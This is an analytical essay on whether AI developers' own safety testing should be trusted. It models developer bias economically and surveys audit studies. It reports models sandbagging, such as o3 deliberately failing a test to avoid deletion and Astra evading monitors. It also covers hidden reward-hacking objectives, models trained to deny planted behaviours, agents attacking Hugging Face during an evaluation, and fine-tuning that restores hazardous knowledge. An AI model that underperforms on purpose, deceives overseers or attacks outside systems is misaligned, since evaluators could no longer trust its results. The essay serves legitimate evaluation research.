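# Do AI developers know too much about their own models to leave the testing to others?

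## The argument for letting developers test their own models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, puts the cut-off at about a year behind the state of the art. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for danger and publish their conclusions. Outside organisations test them too, but a developer has a good deal that outside testers usually don't, starting with the model itself. That advantage is an argument for self-assessment, in which the developer tests its own model and governments, customers and the public rely on its conclusion.

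### What developers test, and who else does

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help a malicious user cause harm. They usually cover biological and chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and automating AI research. Propensity tests measure whether the model deceives its users, strays beyond its assigned task, or exploits a flaw in a test to get a higher score (reward hacking) when nobody has asked for harm. Anthropic ran both kinds on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and also checked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model distinguishes a test from real use.

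A model can do badly on one kind of safety test and well on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger precautions. The same document reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

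Testing starts well before release and continues afterwards. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely as coding agents, and since launch it has automatically monitored all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

Developers' own employees do most of the testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier companies' industry body, describes the usual two stages. Internal teams first check whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they test the precautions and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. External evaluators, meaning people or organisations outside the developer, also test models or review the developer's evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has examined frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The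 US government has a counterpart, CAISI. Private evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that specialises in what models can do autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming.

Developers publish the results in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and lists the tests and their scores. Developers revise these cards. OpenAI had made six entries in the change log of Astra's card within four weeks, one of them to correct scores on a health benchmark after a misconfigured test. In a risk report, the developer argues for its view of how large the risk from its models is and gives its evidence. METR (2026), for instance, reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research was low. Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered four threats in 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's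 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Outsiders also reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report, nearly twelve weeks after the report appeared. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

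### One cyber test, from inside and from outside

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can carry out a long cyber task by itself. They build a simulated company network of twenty machines, known as a cyber range, give the model one ordinary user account, and ask it to reach the customer database and copy it. Real assessments include such tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations alongside range tests by the UK institute.

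The model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Whoever holds the weights can run the model against the network as often as their computers allow. They can also alter it and look inside it.

A developer can run the same break-in test on a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, to see whether the ability grew slowly or appeared recently. It can also test a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, so that a refusal doesn't end the test early. Anthropic used similar versions when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 for refusals and for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model under test). It sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version, according to a passage of its system card quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System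 Card Part 2*.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do. On its first run through the network, the model might stall at machine four because it has lost track of the passwords it found. The testers then add a file for notes and a network scanner, and allow fifty attempts instead of one. Now the model reaches the database in three of the fifty runs. Its weights are the same. The testers have mostly changed the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so a low score may only mean that they didn't try very hard. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI therefore asked assessors to disclose the harness, tools, elicitation methods and resources behind a result.

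An outside tester with *black-box access* can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Such a tester can still build a good harness, but if the model stops at machine four, the tester has only the text to judge whether the model lacked the skill, its refusal training stopped it, or it was sandbagging. A tester with *white-box access* can also inspect or change the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This tester can search the activations for traces of a refusal, or train the refusals away and run the break-in again.

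### The argument in four steps

The case for relying on the developer then goes as follows:

1. Developers hold five things that outside testers usually lack: the weights, the record of training, the checkpoints, practice at eliciting the model's abilities, and time with it before release (plus the staff and computing power to use that time).
2. Each of the five makes a test more accurate.
3. Developers cannot hand them over at an acceptable cost in security, secrecy and time.
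4. So everyone else should rely on the developer's own assessment.

Together the five make up the developer's information advantage, which is whatever it knows or can observe about the model and outsiders cannot. This description of who holds what is broadly right, but a company can hold information without having noticed what is in it. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters against misuse, that it had not spotted earlier. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors catching it.

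Some of the best evidence that greater access to a model makes testing more accurate comes from outside testers, who have complained for years about lacking it. ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later quoted a passage saying that a reliable judgment would still require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training on top of the finished model). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. It argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company during an evaluation, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

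Apollo, though, used the point to argue for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to its systems and staff. If access makes tests better, one can either trust the people who already have it or give it to more people. The better choice depends almost entirely on the drawbacks of sharing access.

The security risk of outside testing is clearest with a model's weights. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them, and each additional holder of a copy is another place it could be stolen from. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also reports a fear that evaluators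 might carry secrets to rival companies. One of its sources pointed out that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the very thing an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

The Frontier Model Forum noted that re-running a developer's full set of tests takes substantial time and computing power. It added that exact replication may be impossible when the methods depend on infrastructure that the developer cannot securely share.

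OpenAI has described a case that largely follows this reasoning. When it was preparing gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), it wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model further until it became seriously dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did that training itself and asked outsiders to review the work, not to repeat it. Its reason, given in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), was that such experiments need infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others.

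Outsiders here lacked the capacity to run the experiment. Secrecy of the weights can hardly have been the obstacle, since OpenAI was about to publish them. OpenAI showed the reviewers its methods and evidence rather than concluding that people should take its word for the result. Sharing these takes far fewer resources than giving reviewers the means to repeat everything. So even where developers can't hand over the five advantages, it doesn't follow that others should rely on self-assessment, because developers may still be able to share enough for someone else to check their reasoning.

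### Indispensable, or enough?

The claims about developers' advantages in testing their own models support the conclusion that internal testing is indispensable, in the sense that an assessment without it would be worse. They don't establish that internal testing is enough for others to rely on without an outside check. That conclusion would also require that outsiders can't get a useful share of the developer's advantages, that reviewing evidence is a poor substitute for producing it, and that the developer's information improves its conclusions by more than its stake in the answer distorts them.

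The Frontier Model Forum holds the weak conclusion. Outside assessments, its report says, "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes, and the reason it gives is the deep knowledge that internal teams have of their own systems. It assigns outsiders real work:

- confirming the developer's results, by replication or by reviewing its methods and reasoning;
- testing the same safety claims by methods of their own;
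- supplying expertise or capacity that the company lacks, for instance on biological weapons.

The Forum still sees a role for outside assessment, which it thinks is most valuable for models near a capability threshold. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far below one. In this scheme, the developer decides when to call in assessors and how much to show them, and the Forum recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary.

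OpenAI's stated reasons for external testing count more directly against the strong version of the argument. It says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation" and blind spots, bring different methods, and help the public trust its claims. It has given some of them early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards, and the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning before it answers), which helps them spot sandbagging. By default, however, assessors get the model that the public will get, with deeper access only where OpenAI considers it necessary, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

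Brundage and colleagues make the opposing case, for regular third-party audits. They say that company statements benefit from inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders are credible but often lack access. They think internal evaluations fall short even when everybody is honest, because a developer can't foresee all the ways its system might do harm and a close-knit team tends to talk itself out of its doubts. They add that developers are under commercial pressure to ship. They also report that pre-release tests by the UK and US institutes have found problems that developers then fixed.

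Brundage and colleagues write that auditing complements internal safety work rather than replacing it, which is close to the Forum's own wording. Both sides therefore agree that developers should keep testing their own models, but they disagree about the drawbacks of sharing sensitive material with outsiders. Supporters of auditing point out that companies already show such material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under strict terms, and see no reason why AI should be fundamentally different. They concede that their most demanding level of audit, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, isn't feasible yet.

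Anthropic now takes much the same view of sharing. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares itself to a large bank, which knows its own risks better than any outside observer, and concludes that regulators are right to station examiners inside such banks. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own, and it has begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's.

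So none of these organisations defends the strong conclusion, but it still matters because it describes what happens by default. When no outsider has reviewed a developer's evidence, the public relies on the developer's own assessment. Outside review of unpublished evidence remains largely voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still draw on public information and public products. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report and had not used it.

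The four steps leave four questions open. Must outsiders go without all five advantages? How much does each advantage improve the accuracy of testing? Could developers share the advantages without unacceptable drawbacks? If they did, would the knowledge that only the developer still had be worth more than an independent check?

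## When better information outweighs bias: a simple model

A developer's extra knowledge outweighs an outsider's independence if the developer's bias towards convenient answers causes less error than the outsider's more limited information. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in financial advisers, managers and salesmen, and the simplest model of it takes only a few lines.

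We can place the risk from an AI model on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as dangerous as anybody fears). A regulator doesn't know the true risk and has to choose a level of precaution on the same scale, ideally one equal to the risk. Its loss is the square of the gap between the two, so a gap of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a gap of 0.1.

Suppose the developer knows the true level, but its verdict is always too low by an amount *b*, its bias. A regulator that follows the developer loses *b*² every time. An outsider's verdicts average out to the true level but have a standard deviation of *s*, roughly the size of a typical miss, so a regulator that follows the outsider loses *s*² on average. The regulator should therefore rely on self-assessment only when *b* is smaller than *s*.

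Take *b* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3. The developer's verdict costs 0.04 and the outsider's costs 0.09, so the regulator should rely on the developer. Now let the outsider work with the weights and the checkpoints, and suppose this cuts *s* to 0.15. The outsider's verdict now costs 0.0225 and the regulator should switch, although the developer is no more biased than before and knows no less. (These numbers are invented. How much access really improves a test is a matter for measurement.)

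The value of *s* depends on what the developer lets the outsider see. With a bias of 0.2, the developer wins the comparison as long as it keeps *s* above 0.2. The developer may know more than outsiders do, but that is a poor reason for self-assessment if outsiders would know nearly as much with better access. The fair comparison is with an outsider who has the best access a regulator could reasonably require, counting the drawbacks of that access against the outsider. In the example, deeper access is worth having if the harm from theft, leaks and delay is less than 0.0175 on the same scale, which is the gap between 0.04 and 0.0225.

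Squared error treats too much precaution as being as bad as too little, which seems wrong for catastrophes. Correcting this weakens the case for self-assessment, but less than one might expect. If too little precaution is three times as bad, the developer's loss triples to 0.12, while the less informed outsider's loss only doubles, to 0.18, because about half of the outsider's errors are toward too much precaution. Self-assessment then has the lower loss while *b* is below about 0.8 times *s*.

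### Why the regulator can't just correct for the bias

If everybody knows that the developer's verdicts are 0.2 too low, the regulator could add 0.2 back. This works if the bias is a habit that the developer can't adjust, but a developer that anticipates the correction will subtract 0.4 instead.

Wolitzky (2024) gives a small example of this problem in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, reversed here so that the adviser wants a low answer. The risk is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the adviser wants the regulator to act as if it were 3/16 lower than it is. Suppose the regulator believes whatever it hears. When the true risk is 3/4, an honest report leads the regulator to act on a figure 3/16 above the one the adviser wants, while a report of 1/2 leads it to act on one only 1/16 below. The adviser therefore reports 1/2, so the regulator can't keep taking its reports at face value.

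Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an expert with a bias can't credibly report the number it knows, but can credibly report which of several intervals the number lies in. The bias determines how many intervals there are. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, a paper on the regulation of financial advisers, solves the case in which every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each interval must then be 4*b* longer than its neighbour.

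With *b* = 0.2, the developer's reports can distinguish at most two intervals of risk, 0 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. So a developer that knows the risk exactly can credibly say only whether it is in the top tenth of the scale. The boundary is 0.9 because a developer whose AI model has exactly that risk is indifferent between the two reports. That developer would like a precaution level of 0.7. The regulator picks the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.45 for the lower and 0.95 for the upper, and both are 0.25 away from 0.7. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the regulator can learn nothing from the developer's report.

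The regulator loses 0.061 on average when it listens like this and then decides for itself. It would have lost 0.04 if it had committed in advance to accept the developer's verdict. Ottaviani shows that in this setting, delegating the decision beats listening whenever the developer's report conveys any information, because a developer whose verdict won't be second-guessed has no reason to make it vague. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that handing the decision to a better-informed agent beats asking for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. This is probably the best theoretical argument for self-assessment, but it requires a firm commitment to accept the verdict, which the public can't make when reading a system card.

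Even a regulator that knows nothing should not follow a developer that is too biased. On its own, such a regulator should choose 0.5. Its loss is then the average squared distance between 0.5 and a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Following the developer gives a loss of *b*², so delegation is better when *b* is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.289. This assumes the developer has perfect knowledge. Ottaviani also treats an adviser who learns the truth only with probability *t*, otherwise receives a meaningless signal, and can't tell which has happened. Comparing his formula for that case with 1/12 gives a cutoff for *b* of *t* times 0.289, so a developer with a bias of 0.2 would need to learn the truth at least about 70% of the time to be worth following.

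The same benchmark reveals a weakness in the opening example. An outsider with *s* = 0.3 does slightly worse than a regulator that answers 0.5 every time, so a sensible regulator wouldn't take that outsider's verdict literally. It would move the verdict about halfway towards 0.5, which reduces the loss to 0.043. The developer's loss is still lower, but only slightly.

A regulator can also delegate within limits. Ottaviani, following earlier work by Bengt Holmström, shows that the best arrangement lets the adviser choose freely up to a fixed bound. Here the regulator would accept the developer's verdict but never set precaution below 0.2, much as a law might require some safeguards for every frontier model.

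| What the regulator does (developer's bias 0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Follows an outsider with *s* = 0.3, literally | 0.090 |
| Answers 0.5 without asking anybody | 0.083 |
| Hears the developer, then decides for itself | 0.061 |
| Accepts the developer's verdict | 0.040 |
| Accepts it, but never goes below 0.2 | 0.029 |
| Follows an outsider with *s* = 0.15 | 0.0225 |

The fixed minimum helps because the regulator sets it before hearing from the developer. But Dessein finds that keeping a right to veto the verdict afterwards usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

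These results depend on the assumption that precaution comes in degrees. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on approval decisions, finds that when the choice is yes or no and the decision-maker has no information of its own, delegation leads to the same outcome as advice, and a larger bias lets more bad projects through. Whether to release an AI model looks more like this case, while the choice of safeguards looks more like Dessein's.

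Published reports raise a further problem, because some readers discount them and others don't. Ottaviani finds that if a share *p* of the audience is sceptical, the adviser shades its report by *b*/(1 − *p*). With half the audience sceptical, a bias of 0.2 produces a report that is off by 0.4. The sceptics undo the shading and learn the truth, and everybody else is misled twice as badly as they would have been if nobody had been sceptical. (Ottaviani suspects that the harm from educating only part of the audience may not carry over to a scale with fixed ends.)

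### When outsiders can check the evidence

So far the developer has offered only a verdict, but it can also offer evidence that a reviewer can verify, such as transcripts and scores. This changes the analysis considerably, because the developer can then withhold evidence but not misreport it.

Suppose every developer runs the same test, which gives a danger score from 1 to 10, and each wants to look safe. At first, outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average score of 5.5, so any developer with a 5 or less gains by publishing. That leaves scores of 6 to 10 among the silent, with an average of 8, so those with a 6 or a 7 publish too. This goes on until only the 10s are silent, and outsiders can then infer that any silent developer scored a 10.

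Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this, in which a salesman or a regulated firm holds the data. The buyer does best with "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, and the seller then does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. If this result held for AI, outsiders could get the developer's information without special access by treating gaps in a system card as bad news.

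However, Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. He pointed out that his setup in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left open the case where the buyer doesn't know how much data the seller has. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers are reluctant to release forecasts even when publishing them wouldn't hurt the firm. If investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers can no longer read silence as proof of low quality, so some information always stays hidden.

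Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran a particular test, and that the result would be a risk score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer then publishes any result below about 0.59 and withholds the rest. The silent group includes developers that never ran the test, whose average risk is 0.5, and developers with results above 0.59, whose average is about 0.79. The average across both is 0.59, so a rational reader will assign that risk to a silent developer. A developer that has measured 0.95 therefore looks much safer by saying nothing. If outsiders are 90% sure that the test took place, the cutoff rises to 0.76, and it reaches 1 only when they are certain.

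AI testing seems closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's. Readers of a system card usually can't tell how many unlisted tests the developer ran, on which checkpoints, or with how much elicitation. A developer that buried a bad result and a developer that never ran the test would publish the same card, so readers would suspect both equally. Fairly modest measures would reveal missing results, such as a fixed list of required tests or a log of test runs that an evaluator may inspect. Either would put pressure on a developer to publish, even if the evaluator never ran a test of its own.

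Disclosure also works less well when there is too much to read. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only some of the available facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A regulator with time to read only ten of a hundred results should expect to see the ten best, and should assume that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten.

### What the formula leaves out

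Nobody knows the size of a developer's bias, and uncertainty about it makes self-assessment worse. As Ottaviani notes, the expected loss from following the developer is the average of *b*², not the square of the average. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the expected loss doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, which is almost as bad as choosing 0.5 without asking anybody.

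The formula also takes the developer's knowledge as given, but the developer decides which tests to run. A biased choice of test can mislead even if the developer publishes every result and everybody understands the test. Suppose that 80 of every 100 AI models are safe and that a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 90% sure that it's safe. With a perfect test, it approves 80. The developer instead picks a lenient test, which all 80 safe models pass along with 8 of the 20 dangerous ones. Of the 88 that pass, 91% are safe, so the regulator approves them all, including the 8 dangerous ones.

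Models in which the expert chooses what to learn are less favorable to delegation than Dessein's. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, finds that an expert who must spend resources to get information passes on all of it, so bias affects what the expert chooses to find out rather than what it reports. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert with authority to decide learns only which action is best for itself. An expert who only advises may have reason to learn things that are equally useful to both sides, and in that case advice beats delegation. For AI, this suggests that giving outsiders a say in which tests a developer runs could matter as much as checking the results.

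The regulator can also combine the two verdicts. If it puts a weight of 0.69 on the developer's (*b* = 0.2) and 0.31 on the poorly informed outsider's (*s* = 0.3), its expected loss is 0.028, compared with 0.04 if it relies on the developer alone and 0.09 if it relies on the outsider alone. So in this model, the outsider's verdict is useful even when it is less accurate than the developer's.

Averaging has the same problem as adding 0.2 back, because a developer that foresees it will shade its verdict by 0.29 instead of 0.2. On average the developer then gets the outcome it wanted, and the outsider's errors add scatter, so the regulator's loss is 0.049, which is worse than if it had simply trusted the developer. Averaging therefore helps with unconscious bias, such as the groupthink that Brundage and colleagues describe, but if developers shade their verdicts deliberately, the outsider has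 to know enough to catch it. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which the decision-maker does something that two informed advisers both dislike if they disagree, so neither gains by lying. He adds that such a threat isn't always realistic.

Developers may also change what they publish when outside testing improves. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that the effect can go either way. If hiding or falsifying evidence hurts the developer, better outside information can lead it to disclose more. But if publishing is harmful to the developer, for example because it gives away trade secrets, the developer may publish less and rely on outside testers, and the regulator can end up worse informed.

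## What access to weights and internals adds to a test

An outsider's verdict is worth following if its typical error is small enough, and deeper access to the model is supposed to reduce that error. But while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

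Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, quote that claim, call it unsubstantiated and argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anybody could try, so a tester who can only send prompts has to guess which ones matter. Such a tester also can't examine the model separately from the company's filters. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

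*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, is more favorable to black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit but also lists advantages: the same test works whatever is inside the system, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who finds something odd in a model's activations still has to show that it affects what the model does.

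### The ladder of access

There are several levels of access between sending prompts and holding the weights, and each protects a tester from a different mistake. The model that stalls at machine four of the simulated company network is again a useful example.

A tester who can only sample the model's outputs runs the attack many times and counts the successes. One run that reaches the database proves that the model can do it, but fifty failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the worst behaviour a tester has found is only a lower bound on the worst the model is capable of.

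Output probabilities make rare behaviour easier to see. Before each word, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, then samples from those probabilities. Suppose that at machine four the model picks the right command once in a thousand attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts will see no success about 74% of the time, and may well report that the model can't do it. With access to the probabilities, the same tester could read off the 0.001 after a single attempt. This works best when there is only one right answer. A working exploit can take many forms, and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the same probabilities can let outsiders work out private details such as the model's size.

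The raw chain of thought can show that a model failed on purpose. In a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, testers gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

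With a helpful-only version of the model, the tester won't mistake a refusal for an inability. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, because the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. They also count seeing raw chains of thought and switching off the company's filters as black-box access.

A tester with access to the weights can also change them by fine-tuning the model. Safety training can suppress knowledge without removing it, and a little further training on the tester's own examples can bring it back. Fine-tuning therefore helps testers avoid concluding that a model lacks an ability it has only been trained not to show.

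Reading the activations gives the tester evidence beyond what the model writes. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. They might record the activations while the model follows an instruction to be honest and while it follows an instruction to be dishonest, then check which pattern appears during the break-in test. Another tool is a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activations into thousands of features that people can try to label, such as "programming error". Either tool may reveal that a model's plausible excuse for stopping is false.

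Finally, the tester can alter the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering. If some pattern in the activations represents the thought "this is a test", the tester can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Without that experiment, the tester might mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour in general.

A tester doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever procedures they like on a model through the developer's systems but can't copy its weights.

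### Four teams and one guilty model

Researchers have tried to measure these gains by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known attempt, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high reward scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model blind found the hidden objective.

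The team that failed was reportedly the only one without access to the model's weights, but it reportedly lacked the training data too. Searching the data might have been enough to reveal the objective, in which case the weights added little. One failure by one team isn't enough to separate the effect of white-box access from the effect of the data.

The test also included only one model, and that model did have a problem, so a team that tended to suspect every model would have looked as good as one with sound judgment. Evaluators who raise false alarms are a problem for a regulator too, so a fair test has to include harmless models.

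### What each kind of access achieved against sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored lower than they could on at least one test unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

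The institute gave a single blue team more access halfway through, rather than having rival teams compete. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations, but it couldn't train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, which it called "the only model that should be deployed".

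Black-box methods caused most of the false alarms. The team expected a better prompt to improve a sandbagger more than a harmless model, and tried many prompts, including Bible verses. But harmless models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task. Cedar improved less than two of the harmless models did. Automated tools for reading transcripts also raised false alarms, even about a small, weak model padded out to look bigger.

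The probes did better than anything else in that phase. Across many tests, their deception scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for any other model. White-box access had given the team the right answer about Cedar, but the team didn't act on it because it had no good way to check that the probes were measuring deception. It had reason to be wary, since double negatives also triggered the probes, and they didn't work at all on Oak, the second sandbagger.

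In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. Overall, though, the team judged only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than coin tosses would do on average. It wrongly cleared Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking tasks, because it ran out of time to train Oak on a solution to one of them. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score on those tasks rose by about 35 percentage points.

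Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the training apparently taught it something as well as uncovering what it already knew. Training also raised some harmless models' scores by around 10 points, which makes it a poor way to detect sandbagging. But in a dangerous-capability test, the tester mainly wants to know what the model can do, so it hardly matters whether a low score came from deceit or a badly worded prompt. Training on a single example brought out everything both sandbaggers had been hiding, far more than prompts or probes did.

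The blue team trained the models to stop refusing, which is roughly how one makes a helpful-only version, but no sandbagger's score improved. A helpful-only model therefore protects a tester against open refusals but may do nothing about quiet underperformance. Training on other kinds of task exposed Cedar, which sandbagged on almost everything, but not Oak. The method that worked needs a good worked answer to the same kind of task being tested, which may not exist for something like open-ended research.

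The two phases aren't a clean comparison, because the team had already spent 160 hours with the models by the second phase. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate success rates with one blue team and ten models (counting an easier practice game). The jump in confidence about Cedar is more convincing than the change from one correct answer to two, because Cedar's scores rose on test after test.

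### Retraining as a stress test

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that answered 70% of a set of questions on hazardous biology correctly. They applied eight methods for making a model forget, producing 65 versions that were supposed to have lost this knowledge. Then they tried to recover it with five kinds of attack through prompts and other inputs, and six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or activations.

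One of the best forgetting methods cut the score from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, so a black-box tester would reasonably have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack. The UK institute then tried an input attack that it had kept from the other researchers, and fine-tuning still did as well or better on 60 of the 65. Every fine-tuning attack took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. The attackers trained on biology papers, so the models could have learned the answers afresh, but one step is hardly enough to teach a subject. The one method that mostly withstood fine-tuning left models that could barely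 hold a conversation.

Customers of a closed model can't tamper with it, so a tampering test measures a danger they don't pose. Che and colleagues defend such tests by comparing them to the way engineers design buildings to hold several times the expected load. A regulator who fears too little precaution more than too much should be fairly happy with a test that errs toward caution. Tampering results also help predict how well ordinary attacks will work. When the researchers added them to a statistical prediction of the worst input attack's success, the prediction's correlation with the actual result rose from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain.

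Developers don't always run these tests. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks, although Meta was about to release the weights to everyone. A developer's access to the weights does little for the public if the developer only tests the model from the outside.

### When black-box tools did better

The evidence that access to weights and internals improves a test is strongest for fine-tuning. It is weaker for reading and altering activations, which did poorly in the largest comparison so far.

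Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. The behaviours included flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and a habit of praising only Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained every model to deny its behaviour. They then had another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

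| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper AI writing it | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper AI | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
| The tester writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper AI | Control of the input format | 51.6% |
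| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper AI | Control of the input format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Altering activations | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where the five tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. In one case, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But two of the black-box tools with a helper found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

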